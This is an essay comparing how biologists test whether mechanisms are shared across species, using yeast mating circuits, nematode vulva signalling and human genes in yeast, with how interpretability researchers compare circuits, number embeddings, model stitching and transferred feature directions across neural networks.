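Baker's yeast has two mating types, a and α. An a cell can fuse with an α cell, and the resulting a/α cell cannot mate. To mate, an a cell needs five to ten "a-specific" genes, which are off in α cells. The pathogen *Candida albicans* has the same cell types and pattern of gene activity, but controls the genes differently.

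In *Candida*, the a-specific genes stay off unless an activator protein, a2, switches them on, and only a cells make a2. In baker's yeast, the genes are on unless a repressor protein, α2, switches them off, and a cells do not make α2.

| Cell type | Activator a2 in *Candida* | Repressor α2 in baker's yeast | a-specific genes in both species |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Present | Absent | On |
| α | Absent | Present | Off |

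In 2006 Annie Tsong and colleagues compared yeasts of varying relatedness and concluded that the activator system is older. The two systems have the same logic but respond differently to damage. Deleting α2 from an α cell of baker's yeast switches the a-specific genes on. In *Candida* the same deletion should leave them off, because an α cell has no activator.

It is hard to see how evolution got from one arrangement to the other, because the new system required three changes and none of them would repress the genes without the others. Britton, Sorrells and Johnson (2020) list these changes in *Protein-coding changes preceded cis-regulatory gains in a newly evolved transcription circuit*. The α2 protein had to gain a region that recruits the machinery for shutting genes down, and another that binds Mcm1, the protein with which it attaches to DNA. Each of the a-specific genes had to gain a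 stretch of DNA where the two proteins could attach.

To find the order of events, Britton and colleagues studied *Wickerhamomyces anomalus*, whose ancestors branched off partway through, after *Candida* had split from the baker's yeast lineage. Its α2 protein already has both new regions, and they worked when the researchers transplanted them into the α2 of baker's yeast. But *W. anomalus* does not use α2 to control its a-specific genes, which still depend on the old activator and lack the new attachment sites.

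The two regions also have another function in *W. anomalus*. In a/α cells, α2 has an ancient role in switching off a different group of genes, which only cells that can mate need. In most yeasts, α2 does this with one partner, but *W. anomalus* also requires Mcm1 and both of the new regions. The protein therefore acquired the regions for this older function, or at least kept them because of it, and they were already present millions of years later when the a-specific genes gained their attachment sites. Baker's yeast eventually lost the activator.

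The region that binds Mcm1 could have evolved twice, but Britton and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same seven amino acids would have had to appear at the same position both times. They are less certain why the old function came to involve three proteins. They think the change was probably neutral, neither helping nor harming the yeast, but they cannot rule out an advantage.

Yeasts have also rewired processes other than mating. In baker's yeast, Mcm1 and five partner proteins bind roughly 4% of all genes. *The Evolution of Combinatorial Gene Regulation in Fungi* (Tuch, Galgoczy and colleagues, 2008) found substantially different Mcm1 circuits in *Candida* and in the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*. *Candida* and baker's yeast also use different proteins to switch on the genes for digesting galactose. Galactose activates these genes in both species, but the strength and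 pattern of the response differ considerably. So whether the output counts as unchanged can depend on how finely biologists measure it.

### One vulva, two signals

The vulva of *C. elegans* develops from three neighbouring skin cells. A cell in the gonad releases an EGF-type signalling protein that induces the skin cells to form a vulva, and the middle cell then signals to the other two. Geneticists have long used this system to study how cells communicate.

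Wang and Sommer (2011), in *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk*, compared the vulva of *C. elegans* with that of *Pristionchus pacificus*, a nematode whose lineage separated from that of *C. elegans* 250 to 420 million years ago. The same three cells form the vulva in both species, and in both the middle cell differs from its neighbours. But in *Pristionchus* the signal that starts the process belongs to a different family, Wnt. When geneticists disabled a protein that relays Wnt signals inside the cell, 99% of 118 worms had no vulva. The corresponding mutants of *C. elegans* have different defects.

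*Pristionchus* has several Wnt proteins and receptors that can compensate for one another's loss. All 50 worms that lacked the Wnt protein EGL-20 were normal, as were 93% of those that lacked the receptor LIN-18 and 83% of those that lacked MOM-2, another Wnt protein. Only 2% of worms that lacked both LIN-18 and MOM-2 were normal, and none of those that lacked all three were. A geneticist who removed one gene at a time would have badly underestimated what these genes do. Ablating single attention heads carries the same risk, because other heads can compensate.

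Receptors like LIN-17 normally pass Wnt signals on, but in *Pristionchus*, LIN-17 inhibits vulva formation, apparently by capturing EGL-20 before it can reach other receptors. Someone who searched the genome for LIN-17 would easily find the gene but misjudge its role.

*C. elegans* also uses Wnt signals, to prepare the skin cells and to orient one of them, so its contrast with *Pristionchus* is not simply EGF versus Wnt. Biologists still debate whether Wnt also helps to start the vulva in *C. elegans*. The organs differ slightly too, since the middle cell has eight descendants in *C. elegans* and six in *Pristionchus*. *Necessity and Contingency in Developmental Genetic Screens* (Vargas-Velazquez, Besnard and Félix, 2019) reports roles for EGF, Wnt and another group of signals, the semaphorins, in a third nematode, *Oscheius tipulae*.

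Drift has limits. *What do rescue experiments with heterologous proteins tell us and what not?* explains that the core proteins of a signalling pathway, and the ways they fit together, change little between animals, while what activates the pathway and what it controls change much more. A biologist can therefore generalise more safely about how Wnt signalling works than about what it is for.

### Choosing species by their place on the tree

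Comparing only baker's yeast and *Candida* would show that the two species differ, but not how one system turned into the other. *W. anomalus* provided the missing information because of where it branches on the evolutionary tree. It was not an established laboratory species, so the team had to work out how to alter its genes.

Some neuroscientists want their field to choose species in this way more often. In *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective*, a 2025 essay for The Transmitter, Farrow and Reinhard argue that reliance on mice, flies and *C. elegans* leads researchers to mistake the adaptations of one species for general principles. In one of their examples, the neurons that respond to a heat receptor in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* seemed to serve only for avoiding high temperatures. Later work on other *Drosophila* species showed that the circuit's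 structure and the temperatures it responds to vary with the climate each species prefers.

Farrow and Reinhard recommend comparing close relatives that live differently, because they will differ in few other ways. In one species of deer mouse, which lives among dense plants, a region of the midbrain controls escape from threats. The region does not have this role in a related species that lives on open sand and tends to freeze instead. Distant relatives are useful for studying convergent evolution. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Evolution in Systems Neuroscience* (Banerjee, Phelps and Kebschull, 2025) proposes studying convergent as well as divergent evolution, since a solution that evolved several times may reflect a general principle. Telling whether two species inherited a feature or evolved it separately requires an evolutionary tree. According to *Incorporating evolution into neuroscience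 teaching*, biologists must first reconstruct the feature's history from its distribution among living species.

Keeping several species is expensive, and Farrow and Reinhard admit that nobody knows how many are enough to establish that a circuit is general. Interpretability researchers can build an intermediate network by changing one part of a network's design or one property of its training text, whereas biologists depend on a suitable intermediate species having survived.

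### From curve detectors to Pythia

The first comparisons between networks were simple searches for the same parts in different networks. In 2020 *Zoom In* reported that curve detectors and a few other simple features occur in several image networks besides InceptionV1, including some trained on a different set of photographs, though it called this evidence anecdotal. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that induction heads form in language models of many sizes, after roughly two to five billion tokens of training.

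Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, went further by following whole circuits through the Pythia family, in networks of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

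Their search method estimates how much a network's answer would change if one connection carried the signal from a contrasting sentence, such as one with the names swapped. It ranks the connections by this estimate and keeps the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the network's performance.

Most of the networks learned each task after a similar amount of text, and the attention heads needed for the task appeared at about the same time or just before. For example, the heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task formed after two to eight billion tokens.

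Individual attention heads did not keep the same function throughout training. In the network with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while performance held up. Another head, which finds the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that ability late in training just as a head six layers later gained it. As in developmental system drift, the behaviour persisted while the parts producing it changed, but here the change happened within a single training run.

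Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had stayed the same despite these changes. They divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and compared the effect with that of ablating everything that could influence that step. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the full effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. These figures stayed fairly steady through training and across four sizes of network.

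This is good evidence that the main steps recur, but weaker evidence that nothing else is going on, because the measurements cover only steps the researchers already knew, and a share of 50% leaves plenty of room for others. The details also varied. Only the smallest of the four networks had no heads for detecting repeated names. One type of head lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small it works against the correct name, but in Pythia it helps by lowering the probability of the wrong one. Its effect on the task is therefore reversed, as LIN-17's effect is in *Pristionchus*.

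All Pythia networks share a design and were trained on the same text, so the study provides little evidence about other families. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small networks cannot do, may allow more varied algorithms.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, directly compared two families, using a Qwen network and a DeepSeek network, both built for computer code. For 58 Python constructs, such as loops and imports, Wilam recorded which neurons were active whenever the construct appeared, then removed those that were also active when the same keyword appeared only as text, for example in a comment. The share of neurons that remained measures how much circuitry is specific to the construct itself.

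The constructs ranked similarly in the two networks, with a correlation of 0.64, and the correlation was 0.67 for 57 constructs from another language, Rust. But this circuitry was most distinct around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, so someone who used the Qwen result as a guide would search the wrong part of DeepSeek. Wilam cannot tell from only two networks which difference between them is responsible. The method also uses the same fixed threshold to count a neuron as active in both networks, which could distort the comparison if their activations differ in scale.

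### Periodic numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison of one simple feature, the way language systems represent numbers. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of values learned during training. Many models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Researchers had already noticed that these numbers' embeddings contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

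To measure such patterns, Fu and colleagues used the Fourier transform. If x(n) is the embedding of the number n, and N = 1000, they compute

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ x(n) exp(−2πiνn)

adding over all the numbers. The formula multiplies the embeddings by a wave that completes a cycle every 1/ν numbers. If the embeddings repeat with that period, the products add up, and otherwise they mostly cancel. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers therefore produces a spike at ν = 1/10.

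Fu and colleagues found the spikes in every system they examined, including transformers (the standard design, built around attention heads) such as GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, newer designs without standard attention, and two older methods that give each word a fixed embedding. The spikes also appeared without a network, when the researchers replaced each embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text. This makes sense if people write round numbers more often than others.

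A spike does not show that a network can make use of the pattern. As a second test, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up the values in an embedding with suitable weights, to work out the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the number's last digit. They tested the probe on numbers that it had not been trained on, and scored it with Cohen's kappa:

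κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect answers give 1, or 100 as a percentage. For last digits, a kappa of 85 means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same ten billion tokens. A transformer reached a kappa of 85 for last digits. An LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, stayed at chance, although its spike at ten was larger than the transformer's. The raw counts were also at chance.

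The figure of 85 slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the two networks were trained with different optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. The transformer was trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, and the LSTM with AdamW. The transformer reached 72 when trained with AdamW, which is still far above chance.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how an embedding can have a larger spike and still be useless. When numbers are grouped by last digit, the total strength of the pattern that repeats every ten numbers depends only on how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. If that strength is zero, the averages coincide and the probe cannot tell the groups apart. But groups with widely separated averages can still overlap, because the embeddings within each group may be spread out even more widely.

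Their proof constructs an example in which each embedding is a single value:

x(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and a tiny B, numbers ending in 3 sit close to 3, those ending in 4 sit close to 4, and a linear probe separates them perfectly. With B = 10, each number's embedding is the number itself, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches, so it classifies at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly. The spike is the same size in both cases because B moves every group's average by the same amount.

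Fu and colleagues slightly overstate the theorem's other half, that a probe needs a spike. They claim it for every linear probe, but their argument covers only probes that rely on differences between averages, including the ones they used. For example, the groups (−1, −1, 2) and (0, 0, 0) have the same average, but a cut at −0.5 puts five of the six values in the right group. This doesn't affect the main result, that spikes alone are poor evidence of structure that a network can use.

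In the LSTM, the spread within groups was very uneven and obscured the periodic pattern. Its groups were about a hundred times less distinct than the transformer's, by a standard measure that compares the separation between groups with the spread within them.

### Data, architecture and optimizer

To find out what makes the groups separable, Fu and colleagues first retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited how much text it could process at once. All these runs used Muon.

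| Change | What the network could still learn from | Kappa for last digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in view together | Text around numbers, some other numbers | 77 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby text and numbers | 72 |
| At most two numbers in view together | Text around numbers, one other number | 53 |
| One number in view at a time | Text around each number | 45 |
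| Windows of two tokens | The neighbouring token | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | Sequences of numbers | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | Frequencies only | Chance |

The spikes barely changed in any of these runs, so the frequencies alone are enough to produce them. Separable groups depend on at least two further sources, the words around a number and the other numbers nearby, and neither alone brings the score close to 85. The experiment does not separate these sources perfectly, because keeping other numbers out of a number's context also shortens that context.

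Next they kept the text fixed and varied the design and the optimizer. Two newer designs that also carry a running memory, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did almost as well as the transformer. Muon gave better results than AdamW for the transformer (85 against 72) and Gated DeltaNet (78 against 70), but slightly worse results for Mamba-2 (77 against 80). Neither optimizer was better for all three designs, so a researcher who had tested only one design would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

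The LSTM failed with four layers as well as with twelve. Fu and colleagues then gave it residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and which the other designs already had. Its kappa rose from chance to 39 for last digits and reached 85 for telling odd numbers from even. Testing this in-between design showed that much of the apparent difference between families was due to one component. Identifying that component was the network equivalent of finding a modifier gene.

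Networks can also acquire the feature without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the networks processed them as three-digit tokens, so each token of the answer was a sum's remainder after division by 1000. Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect with either optimizer. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the task didn't require remainders, the probes stayed near chance, and the embeddings varied with the random seed. The periods also depended on the notation, and networks that added in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

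The same feature can thus arise from different pressures, as convergent traits do in biology, so finding it in a network does not show which pressure produced it. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information. Fu and colleagues offer some evidence that the information helps, since the transformer trained on the original text later learned addition markedly faster than the one trained on randomly replaced numbers. But those two networks may have differed in other ways.

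### The untrained baseline

Counting how often numbers occur gave Fu and colleagues a baseline, a measure of how much similarity to expect with no learning at all. Untrained networks can provide another. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 questions, using a common score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y contain two networks' activations for the same questions, adjusted so that each column averages zero, then

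CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when questions that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

Pairs of trained networks averaged 0.61, while pairs with random weights averaged 0.86. Two untrained networks can agree just because they were given the same questions, since random weights still tend to turn similar inputs into similar activations. Usama and Chang conclude that networks start out similar and training makes them diverge.

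That conclusion needs some caution, because trained networks average between 0.83 and 0.94 in most of the paper's other comparisons, which would put them roughly level with the untrained ones or above them. The direction of the difference may therefore depend on which layers and questions go into the average. Either way, a CKA of 0.85 between two trained networks is not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing.

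Higher similarity did not go with correct answers, either. The networks were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.90) than on those that most got right (0.83), although mathematics questions showed the reverse. They were also much more alike in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct (0.88) than in the layers after (0.27). Usama and Chang infer that circuits for processing input, such as induction heads, should carry over between networks better than circuits for reasoning. Their prediction is reasonable, but they measured similarity with CKA, which compares whole layers, and did not test the prediction by comparing circuits.

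### Induction heads in protein models

Induction heads also appear in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein. Many proteins contain two copies of a segment, often with a few differences because the copies have mutated since the duplication. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two of these models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use one copy to fill a gap in the other. Both models were right about 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% of the time when they differed.

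Pomerants and colleagues found the circuits with a method similar to that of Tigges and colleagues. The circuit for inexact copies contained most of the circuit for exact ones and could perform the same task, but the reverse was not true. In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads mattered consistently. Of these, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away, 43 favour particular amino acids, and the remaining seven are induction heads. The induction heads attend from the gap to the matching place in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid there.

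Other parts of the circuit have no obvious counterpart in models of text. Some neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which helps the network recognise a mutated copy. Unlike ESM-C, ESM-3 uses neurons associated with how a protein chain folds locally. Pomerants and colleagues suggest this is because ESM-3 was also trained on protein structures.

The result is stronger evidence for universality than finding induction heads in another chatbot would be, because proteins and English share no vocabulary or grammar, so shared training data cannot explain the resemblance. The models do share the transformer design, the training objective of filling in missing tokens, and data full of repetition. However, both protein models come from the same developer, and nobody has yet shown that a design without attention heads would learn the same solution.

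### When two mechanisms count as the same

Trott's five axes are ways in which two circuits can correspond, and the minimum is that they do the same job. Baker's yeast and *Candida* have circuits that do the same job with opposite switches. How much more has to match depends on what a researcher wants to carry over from one circuit to the other.

A researcher who only wants to predict ordinary behaviour may need only that the two systems produce the same output, measured finely enough for the purpose. To predict the effect of an intervention, the systems must also have similar backups and corresponding parts that act in the same direction. The best test is to make the corresponding change in both and compare the results. Deleting α2 would reveal a difference between the two yeasts that watching them mate would not. In *Pristionchus*, researchers would have to delete two or three genes together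 to learn much. Reusing a location, such as a layer or a particular head, also requires the positions to match, which is the least dependable kind of match. Positions did not match between Qwen and DeepSeek, or even between earlier and later copies of one Pythia network.

Similarity found without intervention is weak evidence until it is compared with a baseline. Spikes in the embeddings of two networks, for example, are little evidence of a shared mechanism when a table of word counts has them too.

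By these standards, induction heads in protein models and in text models match well at the last step, where a head finds the earlier copy and raises the probability of what it contains. The step before it matches less clearly. In text models, an earlier head records which token came before each position. In ESM-3, heads that attend at fixed distances seem to do something comparable, but Pomerants and colleagues estimate that neurons between the attention layers influence the induction heads at least as much. A researcher could rely on the last step to look for induction heads in a new kind of model, but would have to work out anew how those heads find the right place.

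## Putting one organism's genes, or one network's layers, into another

A more direct way to test whether two species share a mechanism is to move part of it from one to the other. If a human gene keeps a yeast cell alive after a geneticist has removed the yeast's own version, the two genes are interchangeable for at least one job. Similar sequences would only suggest this. Interpretability researchers run comparable experiments when they join half of one network to half of another, or find a feature's direction in one network and use it in a second.

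### Three genes that worked in another species

In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse found a previously unidentified human gene by putting human genes into yeast. Fission yeast needs an enzyme, encoded by the gene *cdc2*, to divide. Lee and Nurse took a mutant whose enzyme fails when the cells are warm, gave the cells a large collection of human genes, warmed them, and looked for colonies. Only a cell that had received a human gene able to do the enzyme's job could grow into a colony. The gene they recovered became known as CDC2. *Using genetics to understand biology* describes a built-in control. The human gene sits on a small loop of DNA that cells sometimes lose, and those that lose it stop dividing and grow into long rods. *An Ancient Yeast for Young Geneticists* counts this experiment among the most important results from fission yeast.

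Researchers first identified the human gene BCL-2 in a cancer of white blood cells, where it keeps alive cells that should die. In 1992 David Vaux and colleagues put it into *C. elegans*, and fewer of the worm's cells died when they normally would. According to *Expression of human Bcl-xL (Ser49) and (Ser62) mutants in Caenorhabditis elegans*, human BCL-2 also reduces cell death in worms that lack a working copy of their own protective gene, *ced-9*, and it interacts with the worm's cell-death machinery.

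The consequences of preventing a cell's death depend on the animal. *The BCL-2 protein family* describes mice engineered to make too much BCL-2. Only 5–10% developed lymphoma in their first year, but many developed a fatal autoimmune disease. Later work showed that excess BCL-2 can prevent the normal death of immune cells that attack the body's own tissues. Worms have no such immune cells, so nobody could have learned this from the exchange.

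Mice need the gene *Pax6* to form eyes. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse gene in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings or antennae. The extra eyes that grew there were the compound eyes of a fly, so the mouse gene had started the process and the fly's own genes had built the eye. The experiment showed that flies and mice have compatible switches for making eyes, but it did not test whether they build eyes in the same way.

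*Pax6* from many other animals has the same effect. *Pax6 in Collembola* reports extra eyes from the *Pax6* of an eyeless springtail, though smaller than those produced by the gene from a springtail with eyes. A part can therefore work in a host even when its own species no longer produces the trait. Failures are harder to interpret. In *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm*, the worm's gene killed the flies under all four methods of switching it on, and some of the dead pupae had no eyes. The gene may have a different role, or the flies may have made too much of the protein in the wrong places.

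### A success rate for human genes in yeast

Like the famous findings from bacteria and flies, single exchanges cannot provide a success rate. In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin measured one for yeast and humans, which last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago. They chose essential budding yeast genes with exactly one human counterpart, because a second copy could have hidden the result.

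*Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* outlines a simple test. Geneticists give yeast a human gene, remove or switch off the corresponding yeast gene, and see whether colonies grow. Kachroo and colleagues disabled the yeast gene in three ways. At first, 73 of the human genes were toxic to the cells, but they could test 66 of these after lowering the dose.

The three tests gave clear results for 414 yeast genes. The human version worked in at least one test for 176 of them, or 43%. Adding cases that other laboratories had published brought the total to 200 successes and 224 failures, a success rate of 47%. The true rate could be higher, because the tests detected only 72% of the successes already in the literature. The rate applies only to essential genes with a single human counterpart, which are a minority of yeast genes and probably more conserved than most.

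Kachroo and colleagues then looked for properties that predicted success. Sequence similarity was a surprisingly poor predictor, because it was informative only when the two proteins shared more than half of their amino acids or less than a fifth, and most pairs fell in between. A much better predictor was whether the human versions of other genes in the same pathway or protein complex had worked. In the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans), 17 of 19 human genes worked. In three complexes that help proteins to fold or start the copying of DNA, none of 13 did. A statistical model that combined the best predictors correctly predicted eight of ten published cases that the researchers had set aside.

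The proteasome, a barrel-shaped machine that breaks down proteins, suggests why genes succeed or fail in groups. Human genes could replace 21 of the 28 yeast proteasome parts tested. Every tested part from one kind of ring worked, while most from a neighbouring ring failed. Proteins in a ring have to fit together, so if the whole ring has changed over time, a single human part may no longer fit among yeast parts.

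One of the failed ring proteins worked after the researchers changed a single amino acid, so a slight misfit can make an exchange fail. The altered protein still worked when they also disabled the site with which it cuts other proteins, because yeast can manage without that activity as long as the ring assembles. A successful exchange may therefore show only that the part fits.

An exchange can also succeed without common ancestry. The human enzyme PMVK is unrelated to the yeast enzyme Erg8 but carries out the same reaction, and it rescued yeast with a faulty Erg8. A DNA probe like the one that found Hox genes in other animals would have missed PMVK. This case is the closest to networks trained from different seeds, which have no common ancestor but can perform the same function.

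Many yeast genes have several human counterparts. Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to such genes in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs* and found that the human copies had diverged in function. Human HMGCS1, for example, could replace its yeast counterpart, but the closely related HMGCS2 could not.

### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the equivalent experiment for networks in 2015. In *model stitching*, researchers take the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of another, the receiver. They freeze both, so that no weights in either can change, and train a simple map between them. If A(x) is the sender's activation for an input x, and B is the rest of the receiver, the combined network computes

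B(M·A(x) + b)

where the matrix M and the list of numbers b are the only parts that training adjusts. Some map is necessary even between two seeds of one design, because their neurons are in different orders. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did alone, researchers conclude that the two layers are compatible.

In 2021 two groups reported that image networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. The following year, Hernandez and colleagues extended the method in *Model Stitching* to layers of different shapes. They found that layers far apart in depth often stitched together well too, although early and late layers supposedly do different jobs.

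Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, traced the problem to how researchers train the map. They stitched together layers from the same image network, where each layer should be its own best match. When they trained the map to make the combined network give correct answers, this held for 64% of layers in one design and 24% in another. It held for every layer when they instead trained the map to reproduce the receiver's normal activations. Training on the answers had made the map produce activations that the receiver never normally has but that still gave the right output.

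In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) connected a sender network that had learned to classify plain patches of colour to a receiver that had learned to recognise handwritten digits in grey. They assigned a colour to each digit and trained the map between them on the patches alone. The combined network scored 100%, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task, although the sender's input contained no digits. Random noise grouped into ten clusters worked as well as a real sender.

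The map could do this because it was trained on the correct answers. It only had to learn to send activations for red, say, to where the receiver represents zeros. These cases were deliberately extreme, since the map was trained on a different task from the receiver's. But Smith and colleagues also found that a network relying on colour and one relying on shape were compatible in the usual setting, with pictures that contained both.

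Geneticists who put a human gene into yeast adjust its dose, but they add nothing comparable to the map that connects two stitched networks. Kachroo and colleagues could therefore attribute a success to the gene with more confidence than a stitching experiment allows.

Requiring the map to reproduce the receiver's activations exactly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes training the map so that the receiver's later layers produce their usual intermediate states. This resembles checking both that a rescued yeast cell divides and that it goes through the normal stages of division.

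### Carrying features between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together smaller and larger language models from the same family. They trained the maps between the models to reproduce activations, without using the correct next token. The combined networks had a prediction error (loss) 8% to 39% higher than the receiving model alone.

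Those percentages look milder than they are because loss is a logarithm. In the worst case, feeding the early layers of the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 into the late layers of the nine-billion version raised the loss from 2.36 to 3.28, which was worse than either network alone. This means the probability that the network typically gives to the correct next token fell from about 9% to 4%.

A single feature can transfer even when the layer as a whole transfers poorly. Researchers can use the feature's direction as a linear probe, or add it to the network's activations to *steer* the output. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language, and these worked well for some languages and badly for others. Features tied to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly evenly, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer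 either well or hardly at all.

The broadest test so far is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. It covers up to 110 pairs drawn from 11 language models in five families, with between one and 72 billion weights. They fitted each map by running the same unlabelled prompts through both networks. They then carried over several kinds of direction, including one that separates correct from incorrect answers and one that separates positive from negative reviews. They measured the success of the first by

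recovery = (accuracy with the carried direction − baseline) / (accuracy with the receiver's own direction − baseline)

where the baseline is the receiver's accuracy when it scores the answers without any such direction. A recovery of 100% means that the carried direction is as good as the receiver's own, and a negative value means that it does worse than the baseline. The table gives the results for school science questions (ARC), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and film reviews.

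| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery, ARC | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar material from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled examples from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| None (random direction) | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

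The receivers' own probes classified 89.5% of the reviews correctly, so the best maps lost essentially no accuracy. The map trained on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain, even though those questions included 600 from ARC. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, while the map was trained only on questions. A map has to be trained on the kind of activation in which the feature appears.

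Like the yeast experiment, this one measured a success rate over many pairs and then tested what predicted it. Whether the networks belonged to the same family mattered little. Coverage may also explain some earlier failures, which Armstrong and colleagues review. In one of these, directions transferred between four families changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

The map is also less likely to explain the success here than in the colour experiment, because it never saw the receiver's labels and random directions carried through it did not help. Transfer results are hard to judge without such controls. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal in which carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and the receivers' own directions 68.0%, but the baseline was 65.7%, so the carried directions added only 5.3 percentage points.

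Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, restricted the map between networks to a rotation. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot rearrange one network's directions to fit another's. For each word, they found the direction that most increases a network's tendency to produce it. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a network towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and they compared these side effects for the rotated directions and the receiving network's own directions. Across language-model families, the rotation did 92% as well as the best unrestricted linear map. This is good evidence that the networks arrange words in similar ways.

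The resemblance was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Directions carried from one to the other pushed the receiving network towards the right word or class in all 437 pairs, but with only 20% to 23% of the strength of that network's own directions.

### Compatible parts in different wiring

A probe taken from one network may read a feature in another even if the feature has different effects there. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three language models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap is partly an artefact, because probes look more alike when their scores are near the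 maximum, but it remained in nine comparisons after a correction for this. Reading a feature requires only that the receiving network represents it, while steering also depends on what that network's later layers do with it.

A part that works in its new host may have had a different function in the old one, as with the protein regions that Britton and colleagues moved between yeasts. Chen and colleagues came across a small example in language models. One feature in GPT-2 small makes a later attention head less active. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on a head there but also made attention more active elsewhere, which they found somewhat mysterious.

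The place where researchers join two networks also limits what they can conclude. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fed one language model's final activations through a simple map into another's output layer, for 34 pairs of models. Some pairs produced coherent text, mainly those whose models divide text into similar tokens. Qwen2.5 joined to Llama 3's output layer answered 68% of a set of exam questions correctly, close to Qwen2.5's own 70% and well above Llama 3's 58%, so the score evidently depended mostly on Qwen2.5. Because the method worked only at the last one or two layers, Gorbett and Jana regard it as evidence of similar outputs and not of similar reasoning.

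This does not necessarily conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' success in carrying directions at half to three quarters of the networks' depth. Carrying a direction requires the map to preserve one distinction, whereas writing text requires it to preserve nearly everything the network needs for its next word. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tried to pass whole activations between four networks with different architectures while they were generating text, and concluded that success depends on the architecture.

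To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to exchange more than one part and test the connections between them. Suppose that one attention head writes a feature and a later head reads it. Researchers could insert the feature into a second network, identify the head that responds to it there, and ablate that head. If the feature then loses its effect, as it does when the later head is ablated in the first network, the two networks share a connection as well as a feature.

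## Whether the well-studied mechanism is typical of its own organism or network

A circuit that two networks share may still be unlike the other circuits in either network. Geneticists face the same problem within a single species, because they choose convenient traits to study as well as convenient organisms.

### Convenient traits

In his 1866 paper on peas, Gregor Mendel explained that he left out traits whose differences between varieties were matters of degree and hard to define. The seven traits he kept, such as round or wrinkled seeds, each came in two clear forms, and each turned out to depend mainly on one gene.

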